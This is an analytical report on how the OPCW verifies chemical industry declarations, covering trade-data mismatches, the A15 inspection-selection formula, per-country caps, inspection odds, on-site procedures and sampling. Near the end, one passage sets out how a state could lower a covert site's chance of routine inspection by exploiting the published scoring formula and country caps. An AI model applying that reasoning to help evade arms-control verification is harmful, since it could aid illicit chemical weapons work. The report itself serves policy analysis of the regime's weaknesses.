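International trade is one of the few areas where the OPCW can check one government's figures against another's. A country that imports or exports more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical in a year must report the total and break it down by trading partner. Every sizeable flow should therefore appear in both the exporter's and the importer's declarations. OPCW staff compare the two and write to both governments if the quantities differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical.

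The results are poor. Declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between States Parties, of which 807 were above the threshold. The two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of those (70%), involving 89 countries. The discrepancies are too large to be rounding errors, since the figures for a Schedule 3 chemical must differ by more than 30 tonnes to trigger a letter.

The OPCW has identified several causes:

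- Some governments lack the legal power to collect the data, and some traders and customs officers do not know about the rules.
- Countries treat mixtures differently. Suppose a firm ships 500 tonnes of a mixture that is 25% triethanolamine. An exporting country that applies the agreed 30% cut-off reports nothing, while an importing country that ignores the cut-off reports 125 tonnes.
- Countries have understood "import" and "export" differently, for example when goods pass through a third country on the way. The Conference of the States Parties agreed on common definitions in 2008, but they are voluntary.
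- A ship may leave in December and arrive in January, so that the two governments report the same cargo in different years.
- People make clerical errors. They confuse dimethyl phosphite with diethyl phosphite, or mistype a chemical's registry number. Two of the Schedule 3 precursors even share an international customs code.

One mistake can produce two discrepancies. If the importer declares the wrong chemical or country, neither the declared export nor the declared import has a match. A shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next can also cause a mismatch in both years. There were therefore probably fewer than 567 underlying errors.

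Even so, the comparison is a weak check on diversion. The declarations contain annual totals and no details of individual shipments, so a missing cargo would be one of many mismatches, most of which presumably have mundane explanations. To explain a mismatch, officials may have to check customs records and ask the firms, then talk to their counterparts abroad. In some countries, confidentiality laws forbid officials to share the details with the other government. A few get around this by asking their own exporter to contact its customer, who then contacts the National Authority in the importing country.

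### Exports to countries outside the treaty

The comparison works only if both countries file. For the four countries outside the treaty, the Convention relies on export rules instead. Since April 2000, it has barred States Parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with these countries, apart from weak mixtures and consumer goods. States Parties may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to them, but must take steps to ensure that the buyer uses the chemicals only for permitted purposes, and must first obtain an end-use certificate from the receiving country's government.

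The certificate states the types and quantities of the chemicals, what they are for, and who will use them. It also includes a promise that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and that nobody will transfer them again. If the buyer is a trading company, it has to name the final users. Products that contain 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical need no certificate, and neither do consumer goods in retail packaging.

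These exports are uncommon, but in their declarations for 2023, seven States Parties reported exporting four Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the treaty.

The certificate's value depends almost entirely on how carefully the exporting government checks it. It is a promise by a state that has not accepted the treaty's inspections, and the exporting government keeps it on file without having to send a copy to the OPCW. That government can investigate the named user before approving the sale, but if it lets the shipment go without checking, the OPCW would see only a figure in the annual trade totals.

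### The British register since 1997

For every year since the treaty took effect, Britain has published the number of organisations that declare in each category. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero counts organisations, not plant sites, and each figure covers activities in the previous calendar year.

| Year of declaration | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | DOCs | Small quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals |
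|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9 | 11 | 132 | – |
| 1998 | 9 | 14 | 153 | – |
| 2004 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2010 | 14 | 5 | 106 | 193 |
| 2015 | 18 | 6 | 91 | 287 |
| 2020 | 9 | 4 | 77 | 258 |
| 2025 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

The number of DOC producers in Britain has halved since 1997, and no Schedule 3 producers remain. Britain still reports on Schedule 3 plant sites, with nil entries in its declaration for 2024 and its forecast for 2026. Most of the National Authority's contacts are now with organisations that handle small quantities, which the treaty does not require it to track individually.

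Some of the changes in the table probably have more to do with record-keeping than with chemical production. Britain is unlikely to have gained 21 large DOC producers between the first declaration and the second, so officials were probably still finding firms that should have declared from the start. The count in the small-quantity column fell from 256 in 2007 to 193 in 2010, then rose to 289 by 2012. The financial crisis may explain part of the fall, but a change in how officials collected the data seems at least as likely.

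India's register grew over much of the period in which the number of British DOC declarers fell from 125 to 84. NACWC's *Declarations* shows 360 Indian OCPFs in 2007 and 574 in 2019. But India added 149 sites in the first two years and only 65 in the next ten, which again looks like officials catching up with plants that already existed.

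## How plant sites are selected for inspection

At the end of 2024 the OPCW had the right to inspect 4,441 OCPFs, and it inspected 137 of them that year. Each year a computer program picks sites at random, using the lists that governments have filed, but the odds are heavily weighted. A pesticide works in a small country is much more likely to be picked than a solvent plant in a large one.

### The weighting factors

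The treaty lists three considerations that should weight the selection of OCPFs: an equitable geographical spread, the information the Technical Secretariat has about each site, and proposals by States Parties. Governments have never agreed on how to handle the proposals, so the Secretariat leaves them out. The current method, which the Director-General introduced in 2011 for inspections from January 2012, is therefore still officially an interim measure.

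The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the method in full but does not explain the disagreement. Governments probably disagreed because proposing a site would look like an accusation, whereas routine inspections imply no suspicion. A government that could nominate foreign sites might also use the power to burden a rival's industry. A government with real grounds for suspicion can already request a challenge inspection.

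How the OPCW uses the other two factors has changed a good deal. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015), a set of slides for diplomats, describes the original method, which dates from the first OCPF inspections in 2000. The OPCW first drew a country, giving every country the same chance, and then drew a site within it. If 80 countries are in the draw, a country's only site is picked once in 80 draws on average, while any given site in a country with 1,000 sites is picked once in 80,000.

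From 2008 the OPCW drew sites directly, and countries with more sites, or more relevant ones, could expect more visits. Governments still wanted better targeting. In 2011 the two ambassadors who led the consultations recommended further changes, provided that governments did not have to declare more information. The Secretariat therefore had to base its measure of relevance on the few details on the OCPF form.

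### The A15 score

The measure is called A15, and it is a product of five factors:

$$A15 = N^{1.5} \times M \times G \times P \times A$$

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make DOCs, including PSF chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly DOC output | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
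| G | Product group codes | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | PSF production | 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since the last visit divided by 10; 1 if there was no visit in the past 10 years |

The product groups with a G of 7 include medicines, pesticides and heterocyclic compounds. Those with a G of 1 include alcohols, carboxylic acids, paints, soaps and fertilizers. In 2011 the Secretariat re-sorted the codes according to what its inspectors had found at the sites. The re-sorting was the only difference between A15 and the previous score, A14.

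Two invented sites, neither of which has ever had an inspection, show how far apart the scores can be. Site E has a single plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of acetic acid a year. Every factor is 1, so its score is 1. Site F has four plants that make 3,000 tonnes of pesticides in total, and one of the plants makes a PSF chemical. Its score is

$$4^{1.5} \times 3 \times 7 \times 7 \times 1 = 8 \times 147 = 1{,}176$$

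An inspection would lower Site F's score for a while, but not to Site E's level. Two years after a visit, A would be 0.2 and the score would be about 235.

The OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance, 10 to 100 as medium and below 10 as low. A site with one plant can reach 100 only if it makes a PSF chemical, is in the middle tonnage range and has a product code in the top group, which gives it 147. A site without a PSF plant needs at least three plants to reach 100, and three are enough only if the site is also in the middle tonnage range and has a top-group code.

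The score is sensitive to mistakes in the declaration, such as the common confusion over what counts as one plant. If Site F's government decided that its four plants were four units in one plant, the score would fall from 1,176 to 147. The tonnage factor also has an odd step, so a site that increases its output from 9,900 to 10,100 tonnes loses two-thirds of its score. The score presumably falls because a very large output suggests a dedicated plant, which is hard to switch to another product, but the OPCW has no direct information about this.

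### Four pools

Each autumn the Secretariat sorts every country's OCPFs into four pools. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D. The Secretariat ranks the rest by A15 score within their own country and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the bottom third in pool C. It then merges the national pools into one worldwide pool for each letter.

The Director-General first sets aside a share of the year's visits for pool D. This share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. In 2015, the OPCW planned 169 OCPF inspections, with 34 for pool D and roughly 115 for pool A, 13 for pool B and 7 for pool C. The few visits to the lower pools are for deterrence, since they give every site some chance of an inspection.

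Sites are ranked within each country, so pool A is not a list of the most relevant sites in the world. A country whose plants all make soap and paint still contributes a third of its uninspected sites to it. The Secretariat rounds the size of pool A to the nearest whole number and the size of pool B up, so a country with one uninspected site has none in pool A and one in pool B. That site can be selected only for the tenth of first-time visits that go to pool B, even if its score is 1,000.

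Some plant sites fall into several categories. Since 2014, if inspectors have visited such a site under the rules for one category, such as Schedule 2, the Secretariat has treated it as already inspected when drawing Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, so it should be selected less often.

According to Gülay, staff prepare for the draw by checking the declarations, running several simulations, correcting errors and freezing the data. The Director-General then runs the program. For the 2022 inspections, the Secretariat used the declarations it had on 5 November 2021. Holding the draw in the autumn for the following year adds to the delay in declarations. If the OPCW keeps to the same calendar, a plant that starts up in January 2026 and joins the list in March 2027 enters the draw in autumn 2027 and cannot have a routine inspection before 2028.

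### From score to probability

For each draw, the program gives every country two sets of points. If country $i$ has $n_i$ sites in the pool, and their A15 scores add up to $S_i$, its geographical points $g_i$ and technical points $t_i$ are

$$g_i = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{n_i}}{2}, \qquad t_i = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{S_i}}{2}$$

The program divides each by the total for all countries and takes the average of the two results. This is the chance that the draw lands on that country. Within the country, all sites share the geographical half equally, while they share the technical half in proportion to their scores. The chance that site $j$ in country $i$ comes up is therefore

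$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g_i}{\sum g}\cdot\frac{1}{n_i} + \frac{t_i}{\sum t}\cdot\frac{A15_{ij}}{S_i}\right)$$

The square roots make a site much more likely to be picked if its country has few sites. In a pool of only two countries, X with 4 sites and Y with 400, where every site has a score of 100, Y has 100 times as many sites but only 5.5 times as many geographical points (11 against 2) and about 9 times as many technical points (101 against 11). Each site in X has a 3.2% chance of being picked in each draw, compared with 0.2% for each site in Y. A site in Y would need a score of nearly 3,000 to have the same chance as a site in X.

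Lowering the score of a site in X has a limited effect on its chance of selection, because even a site with a score of 1 keeps its equal share of the geographical half. That share alone gives it a 1.9% chance, almost nine times the chance of a site in Y with a score of 100.

### How well the targeting works

The Secretariat reviews the method every year. Its reviews for 2019, 2021 and 2022 give the share of sites with high A15 scores and the share of inspections that went to those sites. The OPCW published all three under the title *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020, 2022 and 2023). The last column in the table below is calculated from the other two.

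| Inspection year | High-relevance share of all inspectable OCPFs | High-relevance share of OCPF inspections | Chance of selection compared with other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 2.4 times |
| 2021 (planned) | 22% | 37% | 2.1 times |
| 2022 (planned) | 22% | 40% | 2.4 times |

So the weighting works, but its effect is small given that two sites' scores can differ by a factor of 1,000. The effect is also smaller than the Secretariat expected in 2011, when it predicted that 54% of inspections would go to high-relevance sites. The OPCW attributes some of the later changes to the method's success, because each year's inspections leave fewer high-relevance sites that inspectors haven't visited.

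Nearly all of the targeting comes from the division into pools. Within a pool, the score makes little or no difference to which sites come up, as the OPCW has found in each of these reviews. The figures for pool A in 2022 are striking:

| A15 score | Share of sites in pool A | Share of planned inspections from pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

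A low-scoring site in pool A was more likely to be inspected than a high-scoring one. The formula should produce roughly this result if many of the low scorers are the best-ranked sites in countries with few plants, because their scores barely raise their chance of selection while the geographical points raise it more.

The OPCW concluded in February 2020 that the method "partially achieves" its goals, and recommended changing the probability calculation to favor the most relevant sites in each pool. In its 2022 and 2023 reviews, it repeated the finding about scores within a pool but concluded that the method achieves its goals. The data had hardly changed, so they don't easily explain the new conclusion. Governments were still discussing the method's performance in 2024.

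Part of the difficulty is that governments want the selection to do several things at once. In October 2011 the Executive Council set out guidelines under which:

- sites that have never had an inspection take priority;
- no country with inspectable sites should go more than about eight years without a visit;
- at least 50% of those countries, and if possible 60%, should receive a visit each year.

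The number of countries that received OCPF inspections fell steadily from 2016 to 2019, when it reached 37. Including countries that had only other kinds of industry inspection, the total was 41 out of 79, or 52%. The OPCW changed the selection method in 2019, which raised the number of countries due for an OCPF inspection to 46 in the plan for 2020. Some governments had complained about sites being inspected again soon after their last inspection, and the changes also made this less likely. The OPCW doubted that the wider spread would last, and the number fell to 40 in the plan for 2021 and was 41 in the plan for 2022.

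In 2025 inspectors visited industrial sites of all categories in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eighty countries had inspectable sites at the end of 2024, so the OPCW appears to have narrowly missed the 50% target.

The guidelines increasingly conflict with each other because most countries are running out of uninspected sites. By the 2022 review, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected OCPFs, and another 15 were due to reach that point within a few years. Only four or five countries will then have many left. The OPCW will have to concentrate on those few countries if it gives priority to uninspected sites, but it will have to keep returning to plants it has already inspected if it wants to reach half of all countries.

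### The yearly cap

The OPCW could not concentrate its inspections on a few countries, even if governments wanted it to, because the treaty limits how many each country can receive in a calendar year under the Schedule 3 and OCPF rules combined. The limit is three plus 5% of the plant sites the country declares in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. No OCPF may receive more than two inspections a year.

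The two limits are equal at 340 sites, since 5% of 340 is 17 and 17 plus 3 is 20. Above 340 sites, the maximum stays at 20 inspections.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Most inspections in a year | Highest share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 70 | 6 | 9% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Britain is a good test of the formula because it publishes the numbers of both declaring organisations and inspections. In 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 69 British organisations declared DOC production and one declared Schedule 3 production. Three plus 5% of 70 is 6.5, which allows six inspections. Britain received six, all at DOC producers. It also seems to have reached its limit in 2015, 2016 and 2019, with seven inspections in each year. These figures count organisations rather than plant sites, so the true limit may be slightly higher.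 Britain does not reach the limit every year; in 2025 it had three DOC inspections out of a possible six.

The limit of 20 reduces the number of inspections allowed in a country with many more plants. India declared 574 OCPFs in 2019, for which the formula alone would have allowed 31 inspections. The limit allowed at most 20, or about one for every 29 plants.

When the program draws more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat reassigns the extra inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. This shifts inspections away from the places with the most plants. In the plan for 2022, Asian countries had 59% of inspectable OCPFs but 51% of inspections. Eastern Europe and Latin America together had 9% of the sites and 16% of the inspections.

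The cap of 20 visits a year per country will matter more as most countries run out of uninspected sites. In 2022 the four countries with the most uninspected sites each had between 50 and 350 of them in pool A, and similar numbers in pools B and C, so the country with the most could have had about 1,000 in all. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need around 50 years to see each of those sites once, assuming no repeat visits, no Schedule 3 inspections and no new plants. If only four or five countries still have many uninspected sites, they can receive 80 to 100 visits a year between them. Most of the remaining visits would have to be repeat visits in other countries.

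A cap also makes the system predictable. A government that hosts its last permitted inspection of the year in September knows that none of its other OCPFs will have a routine visit before January.

### How many inspections there are, and the money for them

The Conference of the States Parties sets the total number of industry inspections in the budget. The total was 241 a year until the pandemic and has not returned to that level.

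| Year | All industry inspections | OCPF inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019, each year | 241 | 169 |
| 2020 | 82 | 55 |
| 2021 | 80 | 38 |
| 2022 | 160 | 110 planned |
| 2023 | 196 | – |
| 2024 | 200 | 137 |
| 2025 | 200 | 130 |
| 2026 (approved) | 210 | – |
| 2027 (approved) | 241 | – |

OCPF inspections fell by 23% between 2019 and 2025, while the total number of inspections fell by 17%. Planned inspections of Schedule 3 sites also fell, from 19 in 2015 to 10 in 2025. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites, which the OPCW inspects more intensively, rose from 42 in 2024 to 49 in 2025.

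In 2024 the average OCPF inspection took about 8 inspector days, compared with 18 for a Schedule 2 site and 21 for a Schedule 1 facility. The OPCW also saves on travel by having a team inspect more than one site on the same trip, which it did on 54 missions in 2024. Even so, inspecting all 4,441 OCPFs once a year at the same average would take about 37,000 inspector days, almost 17 times what the OPCW used for all industry inspections in 2024.

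The OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification of all kinds, and €82.0 million for 2027, including €34.2 million for verification. The verification budget rises by 3% between the two years, while the planned number of industry inspections rises by 15%.

India objected to the lower figure for 2026. It argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement on the draft budget, that 241 inspections would be no increase, "but just restoration to the previous level", and that the OPCW could afford them without a larger budget. It made the same case in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* and suggested covering any shortfall in 2027 with money left over from 2024. Britain also welcomed the return to 241 in the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. Neither country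 would necessarily host many of the additional inspections, because each has either been at or near its cap in some years or has enough plants to be.

It is doubtful that the OPCW can carry out these plans. In March 2026 the Director-General warned the Executive Council that the 2026 plan might not be feasible because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. In November, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December. She also intended to use the pause to reconsider the plans for 2027, according to *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency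 Sputnik.

### The odds of an inspection

The 137 inspections in 2024 covered 3.1% of inspectable OCPFs. In 2015 the OPCW planned 169 inspections of 4,278 sites, which is 4.0%.

If every site had the same 3.1% chance each year, independently of earlier years, its chance of at least one visit in ten years would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{10} \approx 27\%$$

If the OPCW instead never visited a site twice, it would visit 1,370 of the 4,441 sites (31%) in ten years. For an average site, the real system is somewhere between these two cases, because it favors new sites but revisits some.

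Most sites' chances of inspection are above or below the average. If the shares from the 2022 review also applied to the 137 inspections of 2024, a high-relevance site would have a 5.6% chance of inspection each year and a 44% chance of at least one inspection over ten years. For any other site, the chances would be 2.4% and 21%.

A government that wants to know whether the system deters cheating may care less about one site than about the whole list. Suppose that $k$ of the 4,441 sites are breaking the rules. The chance that a random sample of 137 includes at least one of them is

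$$1 - \frac{\binom{4441-k}{137}}{\binom{4441}{137}}$$

| Violators on the list | Chance of visiting at least one in a year | Chance of visiting at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 15% | 79% |
| 10 | 27% | 96% |
| 23 | 51% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 79% | Over 99% |
| 95 | 95% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that every site has an equal chance of selection, that the OPCW makes a fresh draw each year, and that the violators stay on the list and keep violating for the whole period. They give the chance that inspectors visit a violator's site, not the chance that they notice anything wrong.

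The sample is therefore reasonably likely to include a violator if violations are widespread, but unlikely to if they are isolated. The OPCW would have a better than even chance of visiting a violator within a year only if there were at least 23 of them. A secret programme at a single declared plant would probably go ten years without a visit.

A government planning such a programme could further improve its odds of avoiding inspection, because the OPCW has published the formula and the government files the declarations used in it. It could choose a site with one plant, no PSF production and a low-scoring product code. The cap on inspections per country would also protect a large country. If ten violators were all in a country with 1,000 OCPFs that received the maximum of 20 inspections, the chance of a visit to at least one of them in a year would be about 18%, compared with 27% for ten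 violators spread at random across the world.

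## What inspectors check during a visit

Inspectors at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF aim to verify that the site's activities match its declaration and that any Schedule 1 chemical is absent, "especially its production" (treaty text, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

If the OPCW's yearly draw picked the imaginary British plant that made 600 tonnes of a fragrance ingredient last year, the visit would go roughly as follows.

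### Five days' notice

The OPCW must notify the British government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site. The general rules for inspections, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, require the notice to name the site, the inspectors, the airport and the time of arrival. The government has one hour to acknowledge it. A government can refuse particular inspectors, but only before it receives the notice.

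According to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the National Authority telephones the company as soon as it hears from the OPCW. The company can use the five days to find the right staff and papers, or to hide anything it doesn't want inspectors to see.

American firms can decline to consent to an inspection. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the procedure. If the firm has not agreed within four hours of receiving the notice, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, which allows the inspection to go ahead without the owner's consent. A firm that agrees can ask for a team of officials to come early and help it prepare.

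### Arrival and briefing

A team usually has two to four inspectors, who travel on United Nations passports and have diplomatic immunity. A British escort team meets them at the airport, normally two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The escorts check the inspectors' equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, against a list of approved items. The government has to get the inspectors to the site within 12 hours of their arrival in the country.

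The visit begins with a briefing by the company. It may last up to three hours, although the UK government finds that one hour is usually enough. The inspectors need the briefing because an OCPF declaration gives little information about the site. Company staff explain the layout, what each plant makes, how they calculated the declared figures, and which scheduled chemicals they keep on site. The inspectors then propose a plan for the visit and agree it with the escorts and the company.

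The inspection may last no more than 24 hours unless the team and the government agree to extend it. The briefing and the writing of the findings do not count towards this limit.

### The tour

At an OCPF, inspectors concentrate on the plants that make discrete organic chemicals, especially any PSF plants. At a Schedule 3 site, they concentrate on the declared Schedule 3 plants. Under the Schedule 3 rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they may follow the chemical through the plant, looking at where raw materials arrive, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the pipes to storage and the waste treatment.

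Inspectors may ask to see other parts of the site only to clear up an ambiguity, and they must agree with the government on how much they can see. In practice, they seem to see a good deal more of British sites than this rule suggests. The UK government tells firms to expect requests to visit laboratories, pilot plants, disused plants, warehouses, workshops, medical rooms, fire stations and security offices.

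An inspection can include the plant's medical room. The UK government's checklist for firms covers the medicines kept on site, vapour detectors, air filters, high-security fencing and the materials that the reactors are made of. Inspectors presumably check these for signs that someone is handling something much more toxic than the declared product. Corrosion-resistant reactors are weak evidence because ordinary plants have them too, but a stock of nerve agent antidotes at a fragrance factory would be harder to explain.

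Inspectors can ask staff to operate equipment while they watch, but do not operate it themselves. They can also interview employees, with government representatives present. The government may object to a question as irrelevant, and if the team leader insists, the team has to put it in writing. The team can record any refusal to answer in its report. Inspectors can also request photographs, but someone from the site or the government takes them, and each side keeps a copy.

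### Records

After the tour, the inspectors compare the declaration with the firm's paperwork. For an OCPF, they need to confirm only the site's name, owner and location, its product group codes, the number of plants, and the tonnage ranges. They check the previous year's production records and anything relevant from the current year. They may also look at raw material purchases, delivery notes, and records of maintenance and downtime.

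If the records show that the fragrance plant made 700 tonnes rather than 600, its declaration is still correct, because both figures are in the lowest range.

Schedule 3 sites face a tighter check, called a mass balance, in which the inspectors account for all of the chemical that entered or left the site's stock. Suppose a site starts the year with 20 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and makes another 600. It sells 560 tonnes, uses 40 and loses 5 as waste. The stock at the end of the year should be

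$$20 + 600 - 560 - 40 - 5 = 15 \text{ tonnes}$$

If the stock records show only 5 tonnes, the firm has to explain what happened to the other 10.

The treaty gives inspectors a weak right to see these records. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, they "may have access" if the inspection team and the government agree that it would help. National law makes up for much of this weakness. BIS requires American firms to hand over everything they used to prepare their declarations and all records of the movement of declared chemicals and their raw materials. In Britain, firms can be prosecuted for not keeping adequate records.

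### Managed access

Firms can protect trade secrets during a visit through managed access, a set of techniques that Britain devised for challenge inspections. They can cover equipment, log off computers, black out irrelevant parts of a document, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* also suggests planning a tour route that avoids sensitive areas.

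Under the treaty's managed access rules, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted online, the host must still make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it has covered or closed off has no forbidden use. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose the fragrance plant's secret is the temperature of one reaction. The firm can cover the control panel display and black out the temperatures in its production records, while leaving the dates and quantities visible. The inspectors do not need the temperature for either of their aims. They can still work out how much the plant made, follow the pipes, and ask what is in each tank.

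The OCPF rules explicitly let a government manage access even to the plants that are the focus of the inspection. The Schedule 3 rules have no such clause, although the UK government offers managed access techniques to firms of every kind. It advises firms to use them sparingly, because a site that routinely covers things up will arouse suspicion and get more questions. In the United States, BIS treats a firm's information as confidential only if the firm has identified it in advance.

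### Stricter rules for Schedule 2 sites

Schedule 2 sites get only 48 hours' notice, and an inspection can last 96 hours. Inspectors check declared levels of processing and consumption as well as production. They also have to verify that nobody is diverting the chemicals to weapons, which is not a stated aim at Schedule 3 sites. In Britain they review three years of declarations, compared with one year at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF. Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, and the OPCW decides how often to return based on what it learns about the site's risk. The government and the OPCW normally also draw up a "facility agreement", which sets out the inspection procedures for that site. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have one only if they ask for it.

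### Sampling and analysis

Inspectors can also test for scheduled chemicals. Site staff usually take the sample while the inspectors watch. According to *Sampling and Analysis*, an explainer from the OPCW's laboratory, the sample is large enough to split into eight portions. One goes to the host government, two are for testing on site, and five stay in reserve in case the OPCW needs outside laboratories.

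The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the sample as a vapour through a long, thin tube, and different compounds come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software identifies the compound by comparing its pattern of fragments with those in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which had entries for about 5,000 compounds in 2014. The method can detect a compound at a concentration of a few parts per million.

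An instrument this sensitive could also reveal a firm's secret ingredients. An analyst with a general library of chemical fingerprints could identify many of the ordinary compounds in a sample. Some firms therefore insist on a "restricted" mode that excludes such libraries, so inspectors learn only whether the sample contains compounds relevant to the treaty. The American regulation also limits the analysis to undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless a wider analysis is agreed after consulting the firm.

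The database that inspectors take to a site also contains some unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group* (2026) lists the permitted types. Most are breakdown products, impurities or by-products of scheduled chemicals, which can show that a nerve agent was present even if the agent has decomposed. Others help analysts avoid mistaking a harmless compound for a scheduled one. The list also includes riot control agents.

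The OPCW acknowledges that the restricted mode can prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. It also warns that the database may not contain the scheduled chemical a site is making, because several schedule entries cover whole families of compounds.

If a result remains ambiguous, the OPCW can send portions of the sample to at least two laboratories from its approved network, which had 30 members for this kind of analysis at the end of 2024. It needs the host government's agreement to send out samples from Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

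Inspectors rarely take samples. The OPCW took them in 11 of its 241 industry inspections in 2015 and in 6 of 241 in 2019, so the decline began before the pandemic. It took samples only twice from 2020 to 2023, then in 6 of 200 inspections in 2024.

Most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, but it is rare even there. At least 36 of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections in 2024 involved no sampling. The OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that under the treaty, inspectors "may" take samples at Schedule 3 sites, but sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites.

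At nearly all OCPFs, inspectors check for Schedule 1 chemicals by looking around, asking questions and reading records rather than by taking samples, perhaps partly because of the effort sampling involves. Sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team and requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space, and the instruments may have to run overnight.

### Preliminary findings and final report

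The team has 24 hours after the inspection to write up its preliminary findings and go through them with the firm and the government. The standard form for OCPFs has one column for what the site declared and another for what the inspectors verified. The team leader signs the form, and a government representative countersigns to confirm having seen it. Before inspectors leave a British site, the escorts check that the team has erased its computer drives and is not taking documents without the firm's consent.

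The treaty allows 10 days for the final report, but British and American firms are told to expect it after about two weeks. The government can add comments to the confidential report before it goes to the Director-General, which must happen within 30 days of the inspection.

### The burden of a visit

The 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 took 1,141 inspector days, so a team of three would spend a little under three days on an average visit. The ten Schedule 3 inspections took 98 inspector days, slightly more per visit.

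These figures do not include the time of the escorts or the firm. The UK government advises firms to appoint a liaison officer and to have the following ready:

- a site map, an organisation chart, and proof of who owns and operates the site;
- lists of the plants, the products, and the chemicals kept on the site;
- production records for the previous year, ideally by month, week or batch;
- records of purchases, deliveries, maintenance and waste;
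- process diagrams, operating procedures and safety data sheets;
- a lockable room for the inspectors, another for the escorts, and lunch for both.

A well-run chemical company should already have most of these documents, so much of the work is collecting them and freeing up staff who can explain them. American firms have to report their costs, including legal fees and any lost production, to BIS within 90 days.

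Some governments have hosted many inspections. India's National Authority counted 383 in the country by June 2024, 217 of them at OCPFs.

### What inspectors found in 2024

The OPCW classifies the problems its inspectors find under three labels, rather than giving each inspection a pass or a fail. It assigns the labels in The Hague when it prepares the final report, although the team leader may say at the site which label seems likely.

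| Label | What it means | What happens next | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | A minor difference between the declaration and the site, such as a wrong address, product code or number of plants | The site corrects its next declaration | 108 |
| Issue requiring further attention | A more serious error or omission, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity | The government corrects the declaration and submits it again | 11 |
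| Uncertainty | Inspectors lacked the records for a mass balance, or the access they needed to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals | The Director-General asks the government to explain, and informs the Executive Council if doubts remain | 0 |

The counts cover all 200 industry inspections, including those at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. The absence of uncertainties means that inspectors got enough access and records to complete their checks at every site, but it does not prove that no site was cheating.

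More than half of the inspections, however, found minor errors that led to a request for fuller information. The UK government says that such errors are especially common at OCPFs. The more serious "issues requiring further attention" usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, where more detailed declarations leave more room for error.

Declaration errors also led to the three visits to OCPFs that the OPCW had no right to inspect. At the average rate, those visits would have taken about 25 inspector days.

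In *Verification* (2015), a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board recommended dealing with such errors by having OPCW staff also visit National Authorities to review how they collect their data. The group thought that these visits could develop into formal audits, and that the OPCW might eventually need fewer plant inspections because of them. The 2024 figures support the idea of audits, since an auditor in a government office could probably catch many wrong addresses and product codes before anyone travelled to a plant. The case for fewer plant inspections is weaker, because an office audit cannot establish whether a site is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

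## What the system can detect and what falls outside it

There seems to be no public case of a routine chemical plant inspection exposing a weapons programme, although the OPCW has carried out nearly 5,000 industry inspections since 1997. The known violations were discovered in other ways, mostly because people fell ill or died.

| Case | How it came to light | Why routine industry monitoring did not cover it |
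|---|---|---|
| Syria's hidden arsenal | Years of questions about its declaration, then a change of government | Syria had not declared the sites |
| Chlorine attacks in Syria | Victims and witnesses | Chlorine is on no schedule and contains no carbon |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Victims fell ill | The quantity was tiny, and the nerve agent was on no schedule at the time |
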